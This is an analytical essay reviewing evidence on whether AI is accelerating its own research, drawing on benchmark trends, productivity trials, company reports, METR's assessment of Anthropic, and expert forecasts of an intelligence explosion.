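The point about small experiments is the strongest because it directly concerns the mechanism. A loop that levels off after two rounds fits what critics of Good's argument would expect.

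His two graphs are much weaker. The first shows a smooth line for AI progress between 2012 and 2025, well below the steep curves of a hypothetical explosion. El Louadi calculated this line from the growth of training compute instead of plotting measured performance. He used a scaling law, a formula that relates compute to a network's prediction error, to work out how far the error should have fallen. Both the formula and the growth in compute are smooth, so the line is smooth too, and it would have looked the same even if an AI had made training ten times more efficient overnight.

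The second graph compares annual spending with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The best score rose by 16.1 percentage points in 2021 and by 3.6 in 2025, while annual spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. By 2025, scores were close to the test's ceiling, so there were fewer points left to gain. A system that improves from 44% to 60% removes 29% of its errors, about the same share as one that improves from 88% to 91.6%, which removes 30%. The smaller gains may therefore be due more to the test's ceiling than to slower progress in AI.

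Nor does rising effort distinguish the two sides, because the standard model of AI research includes it even when progress is accelerating.

### A change of pace

Measures without such a low ceiling do show progress speeding up. Epoch AI (2025), in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its capabilities index, the ECI, rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The faster period began around the time companies started training models to reason at length before answering.

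METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the AI completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but closer to every four months from 2024. At the first rate, the horizon a little more than triples in a year, and at the second it grows eightfold. The tasks came mostly from programming and related work, and the faster estimate rested on only a few models.

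These results contradict El Louadi's claim that the record contains no acceleration, but they don't show a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. After one year at the faster rate, the ECI was about 7 points, or less than a year, ahead of its old trend.

They also don't show a runaway process, which would need the pace to keep rising. A single bend could be the start of one or a one-time gain from a new training method. Naam, writing in September 2026, expects very fast progress but sees no sign of runaway acceleration. METR's later estimate that Anthropic had made two years of progress in one fits either reading. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in October.

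### When a score jumps

Some individual scores have risen much more abruptly. Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of it. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a revised version by September 2026.

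This was an extraordinary advance in mathematics, but a rise from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months need not involve a sudden change in ability. Suppose the odds of solving a typical problem increase tenfold every six months. An AI that starts at 1% then scores 9%, 50%, 91% and 99%. The odds improve at a steady rate, yet the score rises from 9% to 91% in a single year. Scores on any test whose problems are all about equally hard will follow this pattern, staying near zero for a long time and then rising quickly. Tier 4 also had no earlier trend against which to measure a jump.

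Researchers have long disagreed about a similar effect in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described tasks on which small models scored no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. The paper called these abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Such abilities would make a FOOM more plausible, since the ability to do AI research might appear just as suddenly.

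Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, answered that the scoring often creates the jump. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, where the AI gets a point only if every digit is right:

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

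The ability in the first column improves steadily, while the score in the second stays near zero and then shoots up. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps in arithmetic became smooth curves. More than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

The scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than chance on some tasks until their general prediction error fell below a certain level.

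All-or-nothing scores can also be the ones that matter. A company that wants an AI to run a research project by itself gains little from one that gets only most of the steps right. If a project has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that is 98% reliable at each step succeeds 36% of the time, and one that is 99.8% reliable succeeds 90% of the time. As with the first aeroplanes to cross the Atlantic, steady improvement could make AI suddenly useful for a new kind of work. Measuring reliability at each step would give warning of this. Because the success rate can't exceed 100%, such a threshold explains a rapid rise but not one that feeds on itself.

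The clearest recent departure from a trend was in computer security. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability. The review found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Seven months is far smaller than the jumps in AI Impacts' list, but it still matters in a field that moves this fast. If the ability doubled every four months, a system seven months ahead would be more than three times as capable as expected.

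Neither result shows what caused the improvement. A company can raise a score by training a larger model, adding relevant practice problems, letting the AI think for longer, or having its staff invent a better method. To attribute a jump to self-improvement, we would need evidence beyond test scores that AI did research that produced the gain, that people would not have achieved it as quickly without AI, and that the better system then sped up the next round of improvement.

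### How much the absence of an explosion proves

The force of El Louadi's objection depends on when an explosion should have happened. Suppose someone starts out thinking that AI will cause one sooner or later with a probability of 50%. The effect of not having seen one so far varies with the theory behind that 50%:

- If the theory gave a 90% chance of an explosion by now, its absence lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%.
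- If the theory gave a 10% chance by now, the probability falls only to about 47%.
- If the theory expects an explosion only after AI does nearly all AI research, the probability stays at 50%, because both sides expected nothing to happen yet.

The last version is close to Good's original argument, which began with an ultraintelligent machine, so the condition was not added later to explain the lack of results. AI has not reached that level. Even at Anthropic, AI did 26% of research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026.

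The sixty years do count against early timetables such as Good's. He thought it more likely than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and they didn't. The sixty years also count against the expectation that a small amount of automation would set off an explosion. But they should barely change the probability of an explosion after near-full automation. That probability has to rest on other evidence, such as estimates of r.

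The theory of an intelligence explosion will become easier to test if the automation of AI research continues. If AI did nearly all the research at a leading company for two years and progress got no faster, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

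## Tests and company data on AI doing AI research

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and can carry out some small research projects by itself. It is much less clear how much this speeds up AI progress. METR's evidence suggests that the pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while Google DeepMind says its own progress has not sped up significantly.

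Controlled tests can show how much AI helps with a particular task, but most of them involve old AI systems or small problems. AI companies' figures cover real research with the newest systems, though the companies leave out most of the information an outsider would need to check them.

### Trials with programmers

In the best-known trial of AI's effect on programmers' speed, tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers, who worked for METR, decided at random whether the developer could use AI. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of the time, and afterwards they still believed it had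 saved them 20%.

The measured slowdown is out of date because the developers used early-2025 tools. They also knew their projects so well that AI probably had less to offer them than it would offer a newcomer. The finding about self-reports is less dated. Skilled developers misjudged AI's effect on their own work by almost 40 percentage points, believing it had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

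METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and they now needed 18% less time with AI than without it (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more). The new recruits needed 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

In February 2026 METR called these data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

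This kind of selection can hide a large effect. Suppose developers have ten equally long tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and makes no difference to the others. AI then saves 15% of the total time. But if developers leave those three tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured, but can't say by how much.

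In a survey METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. It makes sense for the speed estimate to be higher. Someone who makes a chart in ten minutes instead of an hour has worked six times as fast, but if they would never have made that chart by hand, it probably wasn't worth an hour of their time. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

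### Research that AI has done by itself

AI can make very fast progress on a research task when each attempt can be scored immediately. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* warns against treating the 52-fold speed-up as a real-world gain, because it depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with.

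In April 2026, Anthropic ran a more ambitious test, in which a team of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers study this because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. They measure success as the share of the gap recovered between a floor, which is how well the weak supervisor does alone, and a ceiling, which is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that got the strong model to 70% would recover half of the gap.

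Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared the findings with one another.

The contest wasn't equal, because the agents used about ten times the 80 or so hours that two people work in a normal week. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. Most importantly for self-improvement, the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. An AI can't do much to speed up the development of its successor if the improvements it finds work only in small models.

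Other researchers have automated the whole process of producing a paper. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, *Nature*, March 2026) describes a system that came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote up the results. One of its papers passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Chan and colleagues call this an early proof of concept, which seems right because workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference, and a publishable paper may not help anyone build better AI.

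People still seem to be better at deciding what is worth doing, though Anthropic has some evidence that the gap is narrowing. It collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful direction, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked them what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model's choice was judged better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

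But the researcher had chosen badly in these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model that won 64% of one group and 20% of the other would win about 42% overall. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is now better than the researchers'.

### What the companies report

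By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. In the second quarter of that year, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

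Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. That is a big change, but its effect on output depends on what the AI work replaced. Suppose people still do the 100 units of work they did before, and AI adds 35 units that nobody would otherwise have done. AI's share is then 26%, and total output has risen by at most 35%, or less if the added work is less valuable.

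In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic uses the case as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save the company four years of anyone's time.

OpenAI published a report, *Research acceleration*, in September 2026. Chan and colleagues cite it, along with other evidence, to support the claim that the best AI systems can now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In an earlier statement, OpenAI said that practically all parts of the company used AI, and that agents that write and run code helped train, test and secure future models.

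The code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is public, so outsiders can check a small part of the company's work. Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each accepted change without AI. By these estimates, on a small but growing fraction of the days when a person contributed, their changes would have taken more than 24 hours of unaided work, or about three normal working days. However, the estimates come from AI models, and improving a software product like Codex is quite different from discovering a better way to train a model.

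By contrast, Google DeepMind said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment. The remaining 12% of code changes isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26%, which refers to research and development work as a whole.

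The following month, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Here the term means AI helping to build its successors.

Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI's help might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. I would still give the October statement more weight on whether progress is accelerating, because it refers to a measured trend. Heavy use of AI evidently doesn't guarantee faster progress.

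### From more code to faster progress

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later undo a larger share of them. This suggests that the extra changes mostly worked, but not that they were as valuable as the earlier ones. A target for the number of changes also gives developers a reason to make more and smaller ones.

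Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match, so users seemed to have little interest in the extra software.

AI research has the same problem, and its experiments also need chips. Suppose a researcher spends two days coding an experiment, waits five days for it to run and takes one day to interpret the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast, the experiment takes 6.25 days instead of eight, so research speeds up by only 28%. The gain is larger if the company has enough spare chips to run several experiments at once. Checking the work also takes time, and Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

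Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what eight times as much code would mean for a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions. The simplest version supposes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI helps with nothing else:

research output = (code output)^0.5 × (other output)^0.5

If code output rises eightfold and other output stays the same, research output rises by the square root of eight, which is 2.83.

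Kwa's estimate of total output depends little on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as thinking about results. The estimate is 2.75 times if code is a poor substitute and 3.07 times if it is a very good one. If code is a poor substitute, researchers soon have enough of it and move their time elsewhere. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI made coding at least 23 times as fast, which would free up a lot of time for other work. If code is a very good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and AI need only make coding about four times as fast.

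The quality of the code matters more. AI may speed up routine code much more than the critical parts, and it may use more lines for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. The table shows how Kwa's estimates change. Its last column applies a rough formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. In this formula, the pace of research is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 if compute stays the same.

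| Assumption about the eightfold rise in code | Output per researcher | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| New code is worth as much per line as old code | 2.8 times | 1.8 times |
| AI speeds up critical code much less than routine code | 2.3 to 2.7 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, and AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 1.8 to 2.1 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |

Kwa's best guess is that each researcher produces about 2.5 times as much output, which would make research about 1.7 times as fast overall. It could be higher, because AI also helps with work other than coding, or lower if researchers now write a lot of code they don't need. Kwa's examples of barely useful code at METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between the tasks in a project.

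Estimates differ more on the last step, converting researchers' productivity into overall progress. Greenblatt's formula implies that researchers have to become 3.5 times as productive for overall progress to double. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at around five. Anthropic said that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be about 40-fold if that uplift was fourfold. So depending on the conversion, the fourfold figure from Anthropic's survey could mean that AI had already doubled the pace of progress or that it was far from doing so.

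### METR's estimate for Anthropic

Researchers can avoid the conversion problem by measuring the pace of progress directly and then asking what caused any change. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data, including the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the subject, despite Anthropic's redactions.

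METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how the difficulty of the test tasks varies, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

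The figure also depends on which models are included. METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR said the difference might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

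METR was confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. It judged that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, so the 80% share it credited to AI applies only to October 2026. If the pace had doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before even without AI.

The 80% is a subjective estimate, and the interviews show why a better one is hard to make. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and now they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR's own team wasn't unanimous about the doubling.

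METR's numbers make Anthropic's 40-fold conversion look much too high. The 12-fold uplift that employees reported in October is probably an overestimate, because people tend to exaggerate such gains. If METR is even roughly right about the pace and its cause, AI nearly doubled progress with an uplift of 12-fold or less.

This is still a long way from AI that improves itself without people. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in a statement quoted by ETV Bharat that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of the gain came from researchers using AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. METR also wasn't confident in its conclusion that there was no significant bottleneck, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the project.

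### How far to trust the companies and their staff

Self-reports are fairly good evidence that people find AI useful and that newer models help more, but poor evidence of how much they help. In the October polls behind the 12-fold figure, staff voted with emoji. In May 2026 METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how they were framed.

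Changes in self-reported uplift can be more informative than its level. If staff always overstate their uplift by the same factor, a reported rise from 6 to 12 still means that their real uplift doubled. But that factor may also grow. Kwa suggests that people may spend more time on coding because AI has made it fun, and expects this kind of distortion to get worse as uplift rises.

Anthropic has reasons both to exaggerate and to understate how much AI speeds up its research. In early November 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Investors might pay more for a company whose research is speeding up. But Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress, so a speedup just below twofold is more convenient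 for the company than one just above.

Until November 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration as below that threshold. In April it said that the acceleration was well short of a doubling. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) changed the threshold, and its public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure considered plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

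In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic announced in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that Anthropic based this decision on what it expected of future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner says both statements can be true. The announcement is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic expects,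 and weaker evidence that AI had already doubled its pace.

METR has fewer reasons to bias its results. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. It still depends on the companies for access, and Anthropic declined a few of its requests for data.

### An experiment with researchers and compute

These data cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, such as new staff, more chips and new training methods. A randomised experiment could do so, and Cunningham and colleagues suggested one that would randomise the amounts of labour and compute.

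A company could give similar teams the same goal, such as reducing the compute needed to reach a certain score. Some teams would get extra labour, some extra compute, some both and some neither. After a few months, the company would compare the four groups' progress. If extra labour helped a lot without extra compute, a growing AI workforce could speed up research even with a fixed supply of chips. If it helped only the teams that also got more compute, chips would be the bottleneck.

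The company would have to change the amounts a lot. The table shows how much effective research effort would rise in the model Whitfill and Wu used, if labour and compute start out equal and are weighted equally. As before, σ measures how easily labour can replace compute.

| Labour, with compute unchanged | σ = 2 (good substitutes) | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 (poor substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as much | 1.46 times | 1.41 times | 1.33 times |
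| Ten times as much | 4.3 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |

Doubling a team's labour gives almost the same result whether or not labour can replace compute. If luck alone made the results of identical teams vary by about 30%, it would take about 180 teams in each group to tell whether σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is 2 or 0.5. With ten times the labour, a handful of teams would be enough. No company could hire ten times as many researchers for an experiment, but it could give a team ten times as many AI agents. It would have to count the chips that run those agents separately from the chips used for experiments.

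Even then, there would be difficulties. Teams in the same company talk to each other, so one team's discovery would spread to the others. Good ideas may need more than a few months to produce results. The improvements might also fail in larger models, as the result of Anthropic's agent experiment did, and dozens of teams are unlikely to get enough compute to test their ideas at full scale.

The company could also randomly assign which AI model its researchers use. METR's second trial shows that people won't readily work without AI, but they might accept the previous model for a few weeks while their colleagues use the newest one. Dividing the difference in progress between the two groups by the difference between the models' ECI scores would show how much each extra point adds to research progress, which Cunningham and colleagues had to guess. The company could then check whether that figure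 is anywhere near the 15% that a self-sustaining loop needs.

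## Surveys and forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Nobody has published the results of such an experiment, so many people rely on informed opinion. The best-known forecasts range from 8% to 60%, but they concern different events, none of which amounts to a FOOM. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress in recent years. That is a good reason to think AI may automate its own research sooner than they expect, but a much weaker reason to think an explosion would follow.

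### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of the researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. According to Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), all but two said it could lead to an intelligence explosion.

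The paper is more cautious than that. All but two interviewees, who disliked the term, were comfortable discussing an explosion, or at least speculating about one, as the natural consequence of automating AI research. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 of the 25 interviews, and mentioned compute as a possible limit in 11.

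The sample probably leans towards people who find the subject worth discussing. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 agreed. Seven came from a search for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight from workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and other interviewees' recommendations. Researchers who think the idea is silly are less likely to write papers about it or spend an hour discussing it. Field and colleagues asked for recommendations of people who might disagree, though, and they don't claim to have found a consensus in the field. The interviews therefore don't show that 80% of AI researchers see automated research as an urgent risk.

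Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company researchers said they had seen one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have investors to impress, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers tend to leave universities for the companies. These explanations may all be true, but they don't show which side is right.

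The interviewees agreed most about the near future. Seventeen expected AI to become very good at programming first and then gradually take over research, and the prediction about programming has largely come true. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. They disagreed about what happens once AI can develop AI by itself, which is when an explosion would start.

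### A larger survey

Since 2016, AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, a group not selected for interest in an intelligence explosion. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Some were asked about the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. About half of them gave the argument at least an even chance of being broadly correct, a similar share to 2016.

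This question has an advantage over most forecasts because it takes as given that AI already does the research, so the answer doesn't depend on when that happens. But the respondents answered in 2023, when AI could do hardly any AI research, and probably few of them had studied the economics of feedback loops.

The same survey shows how much wording affects forecasts. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first, but it was 69 years later.

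*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such forecasts, notes that the survey's median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 in the first round, in 2016, to 2047 in 2023. It leaves open whether respondents were reacting to evidence or repeating an old habit of placing such AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 median, 24 years ahead, fits that habit, but the 2016 median, 45 years ahead, doesn't.

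### A tripling of the pace by 2029

METR (2025) ran a small pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict events. METR asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in general forecasting competitions, about a sharp acceleration in effective compute. A model's effective compute is the computing power its developers would have needed to match it with older algorithms. If a company doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute rises fourfold.

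The question was whether, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If it had grown tenfold a year, or a millionfold over the six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year for two years to match that. The experts gave a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%.

METR then asked for the probability under various assumptions. When asked to assume that AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters raised their median to 18%, while the experts' median barely moved, to 20.5%. So much of the gap between the groups seems to come from different expectations about AI's future abilities. Assuming that AI beat people at day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

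The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in a single year. The experts' median forecasts were above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. The gap remained even when both groups assumed that progress had tripled.

METR calls these results only suggestive. The median of eight answers is the average of the fourth and fifth, so one expert's change of mind can move it noticeably. Some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The event could also happen without any recursive self-improvement, through much faster chip purchases, though both groups thought that unlikely.

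### Forecasts of different events

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has estimated a 60% chance that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the researcher Ege Erdil estimated about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

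Two other forecasts from 2026 seem even further apart. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey from April and May, the experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human abilities in all areas, was 2050. The table shows what each forecast is about.

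| Forecaster | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in METR's pilot | Effective compute grows three times as fast as in 2018–2024, for two years | 20% before 2029 |
| Superforecasters in the same pilot | The same | 8% before 2029 |
| Erdil | An explosion produces AI better than any human expert | about 20% before 2029 |
| Clark | An AI can build its own successor | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | likely in 2027 |
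| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Most of the panel agree that affordable AI beats top professionals at 90% of their non-physical tasks, in every such occupation | 80% before 2100; median 2050 if it happens |

These numbers aren't directly comparable. One could agree with both Clark and Erdil, for example. If there is a 60% chance of an AI that can build its successor and a 20% chance of an explosion, which requires such an AI, then the AI sets off an explosion in time in one case out of three. In the other two, building the successor might take too long, or each successor might be only slightly better than the last.

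Similarly, AI might automate AI research years before it could outperform good lawyers and accountants, so the researchers' 2027 and the panel's 2050 don't necessarily conflict. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for singular growth, so they would not count any event in the table as one. None of these forecasts covers whether the progress would be local, as it would be in a FOOM.

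Some forecasters disagree even when they mean the same milestone. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, while Lifland and colleagues think it likely.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict, among other things, how AI would do on three benchmarks and when it would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their predictions with the results. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

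The participants expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on removing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred, so they weren't too cautious about technology in general. Their mistakes on the four AI results weren't independent, since anyone who underestimated language models would probably get all four wrong.

The same thing happened in a later panel, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 33% of a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

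The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' most recent survey, from December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (cited in Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd found that company leaders, who have an obvious motive to exaggerate, were only slightly too optimistic: what they predicted would happen within six months typically took six to 18. Even Naam, who doubts that the self-improvement loop will run away, concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated the pace of progress and that he could make the same mistake.

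But forecasts have erred in both directions. Epoch AI checked a set of forecasts for 2025 and found that most of the benchmark predictions were close. The one clear underestimate was by 20 percentage points, on a test of hacking skills. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, forecasters expected 88% by the end of the year, but the best result was 81%. Todd points out that most forecasters also correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now.

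### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group called the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is the best-known detailed forecast of an intelligence explosion. In it, AI takes over all programming early in 2027, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario contains many dated predictions, some of which have now come due:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
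|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| First AI company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Annual revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the AI 2027 scenario, calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised this to about 75%. Their first estimate would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead of categories. Still, this is a good record for a scenario that the psychologist Gary Marcus had called "pure science fiction mumbo jumbo" (The Independent, *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*).

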